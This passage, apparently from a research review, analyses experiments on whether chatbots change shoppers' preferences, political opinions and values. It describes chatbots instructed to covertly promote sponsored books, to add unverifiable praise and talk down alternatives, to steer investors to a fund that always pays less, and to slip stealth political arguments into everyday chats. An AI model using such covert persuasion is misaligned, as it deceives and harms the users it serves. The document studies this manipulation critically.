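Aréchiga and colleagues also reported that choosing messages by a person's age and gender worked better than sending everyone the same message, but they tested this only in a simulation based on the survey. The simulation was likely to favour targeting, as a made-up example shows. Suppose message A gains 10 points among women and 4 among men, while message B gains 5 and 8. With equal numbers of men and women, sending everyone A gains 7 points on average, and sending everyone B gains 6.5. Sending each group its better message, A to women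 and B to men, gains 9.

If we treat the survey averages as exact, the best targeted plan always does at least as well as the best single message. But with 35 messages and four groups of people, each average came from about 30 people at most. Some apparent differences between groups were probably due to chance, and the gain from targeting based on those differences would disappear with new drivers.

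Later researchers had an LLM hold the conversation, while an algorithm used a driver's demographics to choose which values to appeal to. They trained the algorithm on LLMs playing the drivers. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, give a reason to be cautious about training on simulated people. They tried to persuade about 1,200 real people to act in more environmentally friendly ways, then repeated the experiment with simulated copies of those people. The copies changed their positions significantly, but the real people barely changed theirs.

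Aréchiga and colleagues measured only how much people favoured electric cars overall, so their results can't show whether a message about running costs, for example, changed a driver's beliefs about those costs, changed how much she cared about them, or made her consider them for the first time.

### Priming against matching

No published experiment appears to compare attribute priming with profile matching directly.

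The sustainability study comes closest, but all its groups received explanations that matched their preferences. It therefore measures what a plain mention of a further attribute adds to a matched explanation, which may be very little, but not the effect of the mention alone. The matched explanations also did not favour the sustainable options, since all four options matched equally well.

Other experiments did not test whether raising an overlooked feature creates a preference. Moore and colleagues let some persuaders see what their targets valued, but the game had three fixed attributes. Persuaders could reveal facts about those attributes but couldn't add a fourth. In the flood-barrier study by Yazan and colleagues, no version of the chatbot raised a consideration that the others left out. Doudkin and colleagues compared personalised chats with standard ones, but didn't select features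 that people had overlooked.

In politics, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) randomly assigned chatbots one of eight persuasion strategies and found that supplying information worked best. This result doesn't clearly favour priming. Information can bring up something a voter hadn't considered, but it can also add a new fact about something the voter has always cared about, such as what a policy will cost.

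A direct comparison of matching and priming would have to separate the effect of a new feature from the effect of a new fact. Researchers could first ask people to list everything they would look for in a pair of boots, before naming any features. Suppose a hiker lists price and comfort but not width. The chatbot could tell her something she didn't know about the boots' comfort if she were in the matching group, or about their width if she were in the priming group. Both groups would then learn the same amount, so a difference in the amount of information couldn't explain why priming sold more boots, if it did.

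A hiker who has forgotten her blisters won't list width either, so researchers would still have to randomize which width the chatbot argues for.

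## When a chatbot steers a purchase, has the buyer gained a new preference?

Chatbots can steer many shoppers towards a particular product, even one that leaves them worse off. The chatbot may have changed the buyer's beliefs, changed how much weight they give to different attributes, or brought a new attribute to mind. But the buyer may also have simply complied, taking what the chatbot recommended without coming to like it better. People may comply to save effort, or because the choice hardly matters to them.

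### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro report two experiments with 2,012 American e-book readers. Each participant chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each chatbot search returned the five books closest to the request, and the software randomly chose one to be sponsored. The search page showed ten results at a time, with two randomly sponsored books at the top.

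One version of the chatbot listed the sponsored book first but described it neutrally. The other three had instructions to persuade people to choose it. One of these had no label. Another displayed a "Sponsored" label, and the researchers warned people beforehand that it would promote some books. The last also had instructions to hide what it was doing.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept their book instead of taking $1 | Kept it after debriefing |
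|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chatbot, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chatbot, labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

If sponsorship had no effect, about 20% of people would choose a sponsored book. The rate was only slightly higher with the search page or the neutral chatbot, so most of the effect came from the persuasion rather than the chat format or the order of the list. Results did not differ reliably across the five models.

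### Did the chatbot only find what people already wanted?

It's hard to explain the results by saying the chatbot helped readers find books that suited their existing tastes, because the software picked sponsored books at random and was as likely to sponsor a reader's least favourite of the five books as her favourite. If each reader would have chosen the same book whatever the chatbot promoted, only one in five would have ended up with a sponsored book, but three in five did when the chatbot used unlabelled persuasion.

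As with wide and narrow boots, success rates that add up to more than 100% mean that some people could have been persuaded in more than one direction. Here the success rate averaged 61.2% across five books, for a total of 306%, as if the average reader would have accepted any of about three of the five. This estimate is rough because readers could ask for more suggestions and so see several sponsored books.

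The chatbot clearly influenced which book many people chose, but all five books matched the same request. Someone who asked for novels about the Second World War saw the closest matches in the catalogue, and she may never have heard of any of them. She may have formed a preference among them by choosing one, as she might have on the search page. The chatbot influenced which one she came to prefer, but it needn't have led her to care about anything new in a novel.

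Random sponsorship also makes a new interest harder to detect, because the sponsored books, unlike wide boots, shared no feature that buyers might come to value. A survey before the task asked which factors, such as author or genre, mattered most to people when they chose a book, but the survey afterwards didn't repeat the question. The researchers also didn't have people choose among books before the chatbot became involved. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, did measure people's preferences before exposing them to recommendation algorithms.

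### A book or a dollar

Participants gave up nothing by choosing a free book, so the researchers then offered them $1 in place of the book they had picked. About two-thirds took the dollar, even though the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. In a pilot, almost everyone offered $2 took it.

This test adds evidence beyond the choice itself, because a person who keeps the book gives up money for it. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their books at least as often as the others. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro take this as a sign of "genuine conviction", reasoning that people who had merely gone along with the chatbot would have readily given up their books.

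But the rates cover everyone who used a given version, including people who chose an unsponsored book. With unlabelled persuasion, 39% of people chose one. The overall rate of keeping a book was 37.6%, so if half of the people with unsponsored books kept them, only about 30% of those with sponsored books did. We would need separate rates for sponsored and unsponsored books to know whether this happened.

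In the published figures, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book but only 37.6% kept a book of any kind, so at least 23.6% chose a sponsored book and then preferred a dollar to keeping it. Compliance is a natural explanation for many of these choices. The book was good enough to click on when it was free, but they didn't want it very much.

Even someone who kept a sponsored book may not have preferred it to the other four. The dollar measured how much she wanted the book, and she might have kept any of the five. Letting people exchange their book for another on the list would have tested that preference more directly.

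The researchers then told participants what the study was about and which books were sponsored, and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. With unlabelled persuasion, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their books took the money, and five switched from the money to a book. On the search page, ten of about 133 gave up their books, and five switched the other way. So most people who had wanted a book enough to refuse a dollar still wanted it after learning the chatbot had been promoting some of the titles.

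For those people, ignorance of the sponsorship can't be the whole explanation, but a mistaken belief about the book still could be. The chatbots often added favourable claims about a book's reception or importance that nobody could verify from the catalogue. These claims appeared in descriptions of sponsored books 43 percentage points more often than in descriptions of the others. A reader told by the chatbot that critics loved a novel may still believe it after learning that the novel was sponsored.

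### Talking down the alternatives

The researchers also looked for 11 persuasive strategies in the conversations. Nearly all the sponsored books got lavish praise. The unlabelled chatbot connected sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 percentage points more often than unsponsored ones. It added caveats to unsponsored books 55 points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them flat, brief descriptions 42 points more often.

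The caveats and flat descriptions best predicted whether someone chose a sponsored book, followed by the appeals to personal taste. The models chose their strategies in response to each conversation, so these associations don't prove that the strategies caused the choices. They suggest that the chatbots succeeded partly by making the alternatives look dull. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in 12 models, perhaps because a table makes it harder to describe one option at length and neglect the rest.

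A warning that a novel is slow can lower the score a reader gives it for pace without changing how much she cares about pace. Profile matching, which links a book to tastes she has already mentioned, draws on preferences she already has. Much of the effect could therefore come from changed beliefs about the books rather than new preferences.

Attribute priming may also have occurred, but it would not have shown up in any of the 11 categories. Researchers could look for it in the same transcripts by marking each feature the chatbot mentioned before the reader did and checking whether the reader later asked for it.

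### A fund that always pays less

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, studied a choice that has a right answer, unlike a choice between novels. Investors first decided how much of an income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictitious index but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from every contribution and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%.

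For a contribution of *x* units, the investor receives

(*x* − commission) × (1 − management fee) × growth of the index

Growth is the same for both funds, so it can't affect which one pays more. Someone who contributes 100 units gets 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 times the growth from A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 times the growth from B, so B is better. Someone who contributes 45 units gets 39.1 times the growth from A and 37.8 from B, so A is better. The two funds break even at about 67 units. The worse fund always had one lower fee, which made it look like a reasonable compromise, but it paid less in every possible market.

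Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. When a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini promoted the better fund, 87.2% chose it. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 34.4% chose the better one. Human advisers with a bonus at stake had smaller effects in both directions: 80.1% of investors chose the better fund when advisers promoted it, and 48.8% did when advisers promoted the worse one.

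A random draw decided which fund the chatbot promoted, so we can add its success rates for the two funds. It succeeded with 87.2% of investors when it promoted the better fund and with 65.6% when it promoted the worse one. These rates add up to 152.8%, and the excess over 100% means that at least 52.8% of investors would have chosen whichever fund it promoted.

The experiment therefore passes the test of random direction, but it probably does not show that half the investors were ready to develop a preference for whichever fund the chatbot named. The researchers paid them according to how their investments performed. The funds were imaginary and the software assigned their names at random, so there was little to like about a fund except the money it paid. An investor who wanted more money and knew which fund paid more would have chosen that fund. Those who chose the other fund had most likely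 misjudged the fees or trusted the chatbot to decide.

People dislike fees because fees cost money, so how much each fee should count is a question of arithmetic. If the chatbot changed the investors' attribute weights by making the commission seem more important than the management fee, or the reverse, the wrong weights reflected a false belief about what the fees cost. In Strohmaier and Messerli's terms, the investors derived their preference for the worse fund from a wish for money and a mistake about how to get it.

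The investors' other choices support this explanation. Without advice, 88% of those for whom B was better chose it, but so did 72% of those for whom it was worse. They seem to have relied on a simple rule, such as picking the lower percentage, and a chatbot could exploit or correct the resulting mistakes. The chatbot made arguments about fees in 90.8% of conversations.

Trust probably mattered too. Investors most often sent the chatbot just one message, so they had little chance to check its reasoning. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, found that people paid more for stock forecasts from algorithms than for those from experts or peers, although the algorithms' forecasts were no better. Greubel and colleagues could have separated trust from mistaken belief by asking investors which fund would pay more. Investors who confidently named the wrong fund would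 have had a false belief, while those who didn't know would probably have deferred to the chatbot.

In the fund experiment, the share of people who chose well was less than half as large when the chatbot steered them away from good choices as when it steered them towards good ones. New tastes could hardly have played a part in that task, so the size of the effect in the book experiment is no evidence that the readers' tastes had changed.

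### Can a chatbot create a need?

In a paper on an earlier experiment, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) make the bolder claim that shopping assistants can make people aware of an unmet need, or even create one. They imagine someone planning a weekend trip close to home. The chatbot mentions that the local weather is unpredictable and that more attractive places with steadier weather are a short flight away. Once the person is interested, it sends them to a travel agent that has a deal with the chatbot's company.

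A buyer whom a chatbot persuades to fly somewhere sunny now wants a flight they didn't want before. But they presumably liked good weather all along, so the chatbot may have given them a new way to get something they already wanted. Stigler and Becker could easily explain the sale without assuming that the buyer's underlying tastes had changed.

In a January 2024 experiment, 528 people in the United Kingdom spent up to ten minutes discussing two novels by Haruki Murakami, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, with an assistant based on GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned the assistant to favour one of the novels and told it not to lie. Participants then said which book they would want to buy. About 36% of them would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other novel. People also rated the favoured book as 19% more attractive, which suggests they did more than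 comply, although a high rating didn't commit them to anything. The experiment didn't test whether chatbots create needs.

Everyone had to pick one of the two novels, so the experiment couldn't show that a chatbot had made someone who didn't want a book want one. It also didn't include a neutral assistant. Werner and colleagues argue that results with a neutral assistant would have fallen between those of the two steered groups, but without them we can't tell whether the assistant promoted one novel more effectively than the other.

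In one published conversation, the assistant came closer to creating a new preference. It was promoting *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic love story, to a reader who liked fantasy and crime novels. The assistant admitted that a fantasy reader might lean towards *Kafka on the Shore*, then asked whether it wasn't exciting to try something outside one's usual genres. It praised the emotional depth of *Norwegian Wood* and suggested the reader might discover a new side to their taste. The reader replied that the book "wouldn't be my usual read" but that they would be interested in trying it.

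This reader may have been starting to care about emotional realism. But they had also told the assistant that they regularly read new kinds of books, so the assistant may only have appealed to an existing taste for variety. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know whether the reader later looked for other emotionally realistic novels or moved on to another unfamiliar genre.

### Does it help to know about the sponsorship?

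If steering works only because people don't notice it, telling them about it should weaken the effect. In the book experiments, the share choosing a sponsored book was only modestly lower with a label and warning (55.5%) than without them (61.2%), and the difference could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of four. The researchers also tested the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited people, so the comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment.

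Only 39.9% of people who were shown the labels said they had noticed any bias. Some of the others may have noticed the labels but not thought of advertising as bias. But debriefing reduced the share who kept their books by about five points whether or not they had been shown labels, so people seem to have learned something from it that they hadn't learned from the labels. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that people noticed which books were sponsored without connecting this to the chatbot's arguments. The chatbot sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

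Werner and colleagues told participants that their assistant acted for an imaginary seller who preferred to sell certain books. Even so, 39% didn't detect the steering, and those who did were still more likely to choose the favoured novel. In one version of the fund experiment, investors learned that a bank had provided the chatbot and that another participant, representing the bank, could earn a bonus from their choice. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% chose the better one, almost the same share as when the chatbot had no link to a bank. But the investors didn't know which fund would earn the bonus, so they couldn't tell which recommendation to distrust.

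Advertising in chatbots is still new, and *LLMAdBench* (2026) notes that the effects of disclosure have received little systematic evaluation. Existing results suggest that many people will follow a recommendation even when they know someone profits from it. That doesn't show that they have come to prefer the product, since a reader who is indifferent between five novels loses nothing by taking the sponsored one.

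### Paying more for a T-shirt

*The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025) tested whether AI advice affects how much people spend. The researchers gave 265 people €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, and others used ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products. People who used AI spent more, and those with the steering version spent over €1 more on average than those using search. The items they bought had no better user ratings.

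The steering chatbot did mention features that might justify a higher price. In conversations about black T-shirts that Zac and Gal quote, it told one person that a slightly more expensive shirt could be more comfortable and stylish, and encouraged another to spend more on one that "lasts longer". Someone who had thought only about price might have started to care about durability. But most people already know that clothes wear out, and the chatbot also implied that a more expensive shirt would last longer. A buyer who believed this could spend more without caring more about durability. User ratings are only a rough guide to whether she was right, since buyers may expect less of a cheap shirt and rate it more generously.

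The extra spending could also have come from which products people saw. Amazon's search tends to list bestsellers first, whereas the chatbots favoured established brands, which often cost more. A buyer who sees fewer cheap shirts may spend more even if her beliefs and weights stay the same.

People who used AI reported less trust than those who used search and also found the task harder, so tiredness may have contributed too. Park, Han and Sela (2026), in *Splurging with Alexa*, found that people were more likely to choose a pricier upgrade when using a voice assistant than when using a screen. They attribute this to the mental effort of dealing with the assistant. Zac and Gal's participants may also have accepted a more expensive shirt to get the task over with.

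Watching people shop for something like socks later, without AI, would help separate these explanations. People who had come to care more about durability should pay more for socks that last, while people who had only wanted to finish the task would have no reason to.

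## Can conversation with AI change people's opinions and values, and does the change last?

Conversations with AI can change people's opinions, especially on subjects they know little about, and some of the changes have lasted two or three weeks. But when a chatbot only slipped its arguments into everyday conversations, political opinions hardly changed. Conversations can also change which values people put first, though in an experiment that measured this directly, the change had faded by the next task. There is no good evidence yet that a chatbot has given someone a value they didn't have before.

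### Answers without opinions

In 1947 the American market researcher Sam Gill asked people for their opinion of the Metallic Metals Act, which did not exist. He offered four answers, including that it would be a good move for the United States and that it was of no value at all. 70% of respondents gave an opinion.

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people who answer political questions have no opinion on the subject and answer only because somebody asked. Political scientists call these answers non-attitudes. Converse used surveys that asked the same Americans the same questions several times over four years, and on some questions most people's answers seemed to vary almost at random.

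Random answers and changing opinions produce different patterns over time. If 10% of people switch sides every two years, 90% will give their original answer after two years and 82% after four (0.9² + 0.1²). If instead 20% have firm opinions and the rest choose a side at random each time, 60% will give their original answer after both two and four years. Converse found something close to the second pattern on a question about leaving housing and electricity to private business. Critics replied that a vague question could also produce this pattern, by making people with real opinions answer inconsistently.

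A person with a non-attitude is like the hiker who has never had a view on boot width. If a chatbot leads her to a definite opinion, she has formed a preference. But her answer before the conversation is an unreliable measure of where she started, since she may have ticked "strongly agree" on a whim. Researchers can address this by randomly assigning people to different conversations and comparing large groups, because the whims should average out.

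### Learning about a subject from a biased chatbot

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, chose topics that few people know much about. Their 299 American participants, half Democrats and half Republicans, each discussed one topic that liberals usually support and one that conservatives usually support. The liberal topics included the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against trade in illegally taken wildlife, and the conservative topics included covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder. The researchers randomly assigned each person a GPT-3.5 chatbot with a liberal bias, a conservative bias or neither. Most people used it like a search engine, and about 81% of first messages asked what the topic was.

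On the conservative subjects, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger conservative shift, compared with Democrats who used the neutral one, and those who used the liberal chatbot had about 2.3 times the odds of a larger liberal shift. The liberal chatbot also moved Republicans in a liberal direction, but the conservative chatbot had no reliable effect on them, perhaps because they already agreed with it.

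On the liberal topics, the conservative chatbot reduced support in both parties. The liberal chatbot raised support no more than the neutral one, which moved both parties in a liberal direction. A plain explanation of a wildlife law may be enough to make many people favour it.

The results were the same among people who said they had known nothing about the subject beforehand, and Fisher and colleagues conclude that the chatbots affected how opinions formed as well as how they changed. The design supports this conclusion because the direction of the chatbot's bias was random, and similar people formed different opinions depending on which chatbot they used. The published averages don't show how many individuals would have adopted either opinion depending on the chatbot, but this is some of the better evidence that a chatbot can lead people to an opinion where they had none.

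This is weaker evidence that people came to value something new for its own sake. A woman who learns that covenant marriage makes divorce harder might support it because she values stable families, or oppose it because she values personal freedom. She probably held both values already, and the chatbot may have influenced which one she applied. The researchers also measured opinions only right after the conversation, when people could still have been repeating what they had just read.

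In a second task, the same participants played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. The three chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques but emphasised different considerations. For example, the conservative one talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. This could have changed how much weight people gave each consideration, but it probably didn't introduce many new ones, since almost all adults have thought about schools and crime.

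Fisher and colleagues found that about 54% of the people who talked to a biased chatbot recognised that it was biased, but they found no sign that the chatbot influenced these people less than those who didn't notice the bias.

### Eight weeks of arguments about a basic income

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tested how much a chatbot could change people's views in ordinary conversation. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built their own chatbot, which registered voters in three American states first used for four weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,422 of them to a version that covertly argued against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. Whenever a conversation touched on jobs, money or a similar subject, this version could add a sentence or two of argument.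 The other 1,738 people kept the ordinary version, and at the end 632 of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert argument moved support by one percentage point and the open conversation moved it by 21.

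The researchers chose basic income partly because American politicians rarely discuss it, so people were unlikely to have firm opinions about it. AI companies also have a plausible interest in the policy as a response to unemployment caused by AI. The topic is also easy to bring up, since economic problems featured in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. The researchers expect even smaller effects on an issue that divides the parties.

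People can have opinions even on issues that get little attention. Only 99 of the 1,422 people in the covert group were neutral at the start, so the chatbot was nearly always arguing against a stated opinion. Converse would suspect that some of those opinions were non-attitudes, but the experiment didn't separate them from the rest. Its results are therefore better evidence about shifting opinions than about forming them.

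The gap between 0.034 and 0.36 has several causes, the simplest being that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had heard anything about it from the chatbot. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's daily news digest, but 40% of the group still never heard about basic income from the chatbot.

The rarity of the intended argument can't explain the whole gap. Assignment to the covert version raised the share of people who heard that argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people it reached, still only a fifth of 0.36. The covert arguments were also shorter, as the sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. People who had more covert conversations were no more persuaded.

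Timing probably mattered too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many people in the covert group had last heard about basic income weeks earlier. The estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the day before the survey, and 0.09 among those with an opening in the previous week. This comparison is only suggestive, because the groups depended on what people had chosen to talk about, but it is consistent with an effect that fades within days.

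The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later to measure how long both effects lasted. They cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, and we don't know how much of the 0.36 effect would have remained. An earlier test on the same platform gives some idea. People discussed social media with either a chatbot that praised it or a balanced one. The chatbot that praised it made attitudes 0.17 standard deviations more favourable than the balanced one did, and three weeks later the difference was 0.10.

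Experiments that pay people to discuss a subject therefore overstate how much a company could influence people by secretly changing a chatbot's instructions. They may be a fair guide to what happens when someone chooses to discuss a political question with a chatbot.

### How psychologists measure values

Values are broader than opinions on a single policy. The psychologist Schwartz arranges 19 values in a circle and sorts them into four groups. Neighbouring values, such as achievement and power, tend to go together and those on opposite sides, such as power and care for others, to conflict.

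| Group | Examples | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independence, new experiences | Personal |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Personal |
| Conservation | Security, tradition | Social |
| Self-transcendence | Care for others, equality | Social |

Schwartz's questionnaire contains 57 short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to be successful. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Some respondents give high ratings to everything, so researchers subtract each respondent's average rating from each of their scores to find their value priorities.

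In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Hasibur Rahman, Malak Sadek and Smit Desai combined the four groups into one measure:

personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) ÷ 2

The 4 and the 3 are the numbers of questions on openness and self-enhancement in the short forms they used. Suppose a woman scores 4.5 for openness, 4 for self-enhancement, 4.5 for conservation and 5 for self-transcendence. Her personal focus is 4.29 − 4.75 = −0.46, so she puts social values ahead of personal ones. If her self-enhancement score rises to 5 and nothing else changes, her personal focus rises to −0.04.

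### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

The researchers had 200 American adults advise three people, one after another, on real dilemmas that set personal interests against obligations to others. One man, for example, had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where his partner wanted to live. After writing each piece of advice, participants answered a different third of Schwartz's questionnaire.

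AI was involved only in the second dilemma. Three groups of 50 discussed that dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models' instructions, which named no values, were to act as a "thinking partner" without recommending a decision or promoting any value. A fourth group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations and couldn't reply.

Compared with the readers, people who had conversations became more personally focused by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the change came from higher self-enhancement scores. People's original ratings for self-transcendence hardly fell, so they seem to have put more emphasis on success without caring much less about others.

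After the third dilemma, which everybody handled without AI in about six minutes, the groups no longer differed reliably. The scores of people who had talked to a chatbot fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points, which was only part of the way back. The gap also narrowed because the readers' scores rose by 0.11 points. Giving advice on several such dilemmas may gradually make anyone more personally focused. The conversations may still have had a small lasting effect, but the experiment provides no evidence of one.

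It also can't show that conversation was the cause, because people who chatted spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma than people who read. The people who chatted may have become more personally focused just by thinking about someone else's career for longer.

### Activated values or new ones?

Rahman, Sadek and Desai compare the effect to a magnet that briefly deflects a compass. They argue that a person's broad hierarchy of values changes slowly over years, while the values active during a decision depend on what has recently come to mind. In Dietrich and List's terms, the conversation made success more salient but did not change the weighing relation.

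Activation fits the results well. The chatbots talked with people for perhaps ten minutes and didn't argue for any position, and by the end of the next task there was no measurable difference. Nearly everyone values success to some degree, so a conversation about a job offer could easily bring that value to mind.

The experiment couldn't have detected a new value in any case, because Schwartz's questionnaire measures the same 19 values in everyone, and a person's score on each can only go up or down. If a chatbot persuaded someone that the suffering of insects matters, her score for self-transcendence might rise slightly, just as it would if she had been reminded of her grandmother.

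The researchers did not assign the chatbots a direction, but all three moved people the same way. The researchers connect this with earlier findings that commercial models favour the values of rich Western countries. Another possible explanation is that every dilemma concerned someone under pressure from a partner or family, and people who discuss such a person at length may end up taking that person's side. It would be worth testing a chatbot that dwells on the partner's needs, since it might move people the other way.

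A longer-lasting effect wouldn't by itself show that AI had created a new preference rather than shifted an existing one. Rahman, Sadek and Desai cite a 2014 intervention in which people spent 30 minutes convincing themselves that helping others matters, and the effects were still detectable four weeks later. Most of those people presumably cared about others already, so the effects of reviving an old value can evidently last for weeks. A new preference could also fade just as fast as an old one.

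### One value, two conclusions

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had participants rate on an eight-point scale whether the United States should spend less or more on defence, talk to a chatbot, and then rate it again. One chatbot argued for less spending, one argued for more, and one stayed neutral. They instructed both persuasive chatbots to appeal to fiscal conservatism, the wish to keep public spending and deficits under control.

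The average rating fell by 0.44 points with the first chatbot, rose by 0.18 with the second and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one. The effects of the two persuasive chatbots clearly differed, but the effect of the one that argued for cuts did not differ reliably from that of the neutral one. Wise and colleagues conclude that framing an issue in terms of a value is enough to influence people. But both persuasive chatbots also had instructions to persuade, so the study can't separate the effect of the framing from the effect of the arguing.

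The same value evidently supported two opposite conclusions, just as the wish for a lasting investment could justify investing in any of three drug companies. There is little sign that the value itself changed. Participants also rated spending on schools, crime prevention, science and the environment. If they had come to care more about thrift, they should have wanted to spend less on these too, but the chatbots had no detectable effect on any of these ratings.

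Wise and colleagues also report that the chatbots sometimes backfired when they clashed with people's politics, but comparison with a neutral chatbot gives little evidence of this. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot arguing for cuts, 12 wanted more defence spending afterwards, compared with 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot. A difference of three people could easily be chance. Among liberals, 11% wanted less spending after talking to the chatbot that argued for more, compared with 13% after talking to the neutral one. Many others didn't change their answer, which isn't a backfire.

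The researchers recruited 514 people but analysed data from only 336, excluding those who lost their connection, sent too few messages or did not finish the survey. If people who disliked the arguments were more likely to give up, the chatbots would look more persuasive than they were. The researchers did not follow up with participants.

### Moral judgements after two weeks

Teng and colleagues did test people again, and the changes they found look much more durable. Students in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler or a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating half of the acts, they discussed each one with a persuasive chatbot for five minutes. After rating the others, they chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

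| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The changes lasted at least two weeks and may have grown slightly. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that chatted about pets, so they may not have realised how much it influenced them.

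But because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, regression to the mean could produce the same pattern, though Teng and colleagues report having ruled it out. Suppose a student's answers about the ruler vary around 6, and she happens to start with an 8. The chatbot then argues for leniency, but her next answer will probably be lower whatever it says. The stable figures in the bottom row don't rule this out, because they combine acts that people first rated high with acts they first rated low, and the changes cancel out.

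This kind of drift would also look permanent. It might even look stronger after two weeks than after five minutes, when people could still remember and repeat their first answers. It would help to compare these people with others who gave similar first ratings and then discussed the same acts with an even-handed chatbot. A conversation about pets doesn't show what effect five minutes of thinking about the ruler would have had.

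Even if the changes are real, they are changes in how the students judged particular acts. They rated the same eight acts each time, so we don't know whether someone who had become stricter about the manager's relative would also be stricter about an examiner who gives a friend's child a higher mark. A change in how much that person valued fairness should affect both judgements. The persuasive chatbot also had a modest overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts. This effect had disappeared two weeks later, although people who had heard the stricter arguments did favour more punishment at that point.

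### What does ordinary use do?

Outside experiments, people mostly choose the subject themselves, often one they already have a view on. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had people debate a GPT-4o chatbot on 50 controversial but familiar questions, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. The chatbot began by opposing the person's view.

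On a five-point scale, people's opinions changed by an average of 0.87 points after they debated an ordinary chatbot for at least ten minutes, and by 0.93 points if the chatbot knew their background. People who only read a statement against their view changed by 0.75 points, so debating added little. These averages count movement in either direction, including by people who became more opposed to the chatbot's position and people whose answers varied at random.

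The chatbots' own positions moved by 1.19 points in the ordinary version and 1.48 in the personalised one. In 89 of the 166 debates, the two sides ended up closer mainly because the chatbot changed its position. A chatbot that concedes so readily is unlikely to persuade many people, which may explain the small effect just as well as people's familiarity with the subjects does. Companies can train models to concede less, so the result doesn't establish a limit on what AI can do.

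In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind followed people for longer. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had information from a survey, and some had no personal information. People in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more competent and useful, and personalisation made no reliable difference to any of this.

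By the end, participants were also more accepting of other people confiding intimate details to a chatbot or seeking friendship from one. Many participants may never have considered these questions before, so this is a likely place to find new opinions. The personalised chatbots didn't increase acceptance any further, and their users ended up slightly less accepting of seeking advice from chatbots than users of the plain version.

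However, Akbulut and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot. Answering questions about friendship with chatbots could itself have led people to form a view on it, as questions about tents seem to have done for Häubl and Murray's shoppers. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't measure political opinions or value priorities, so their study can't show whether five days of advice would change those.

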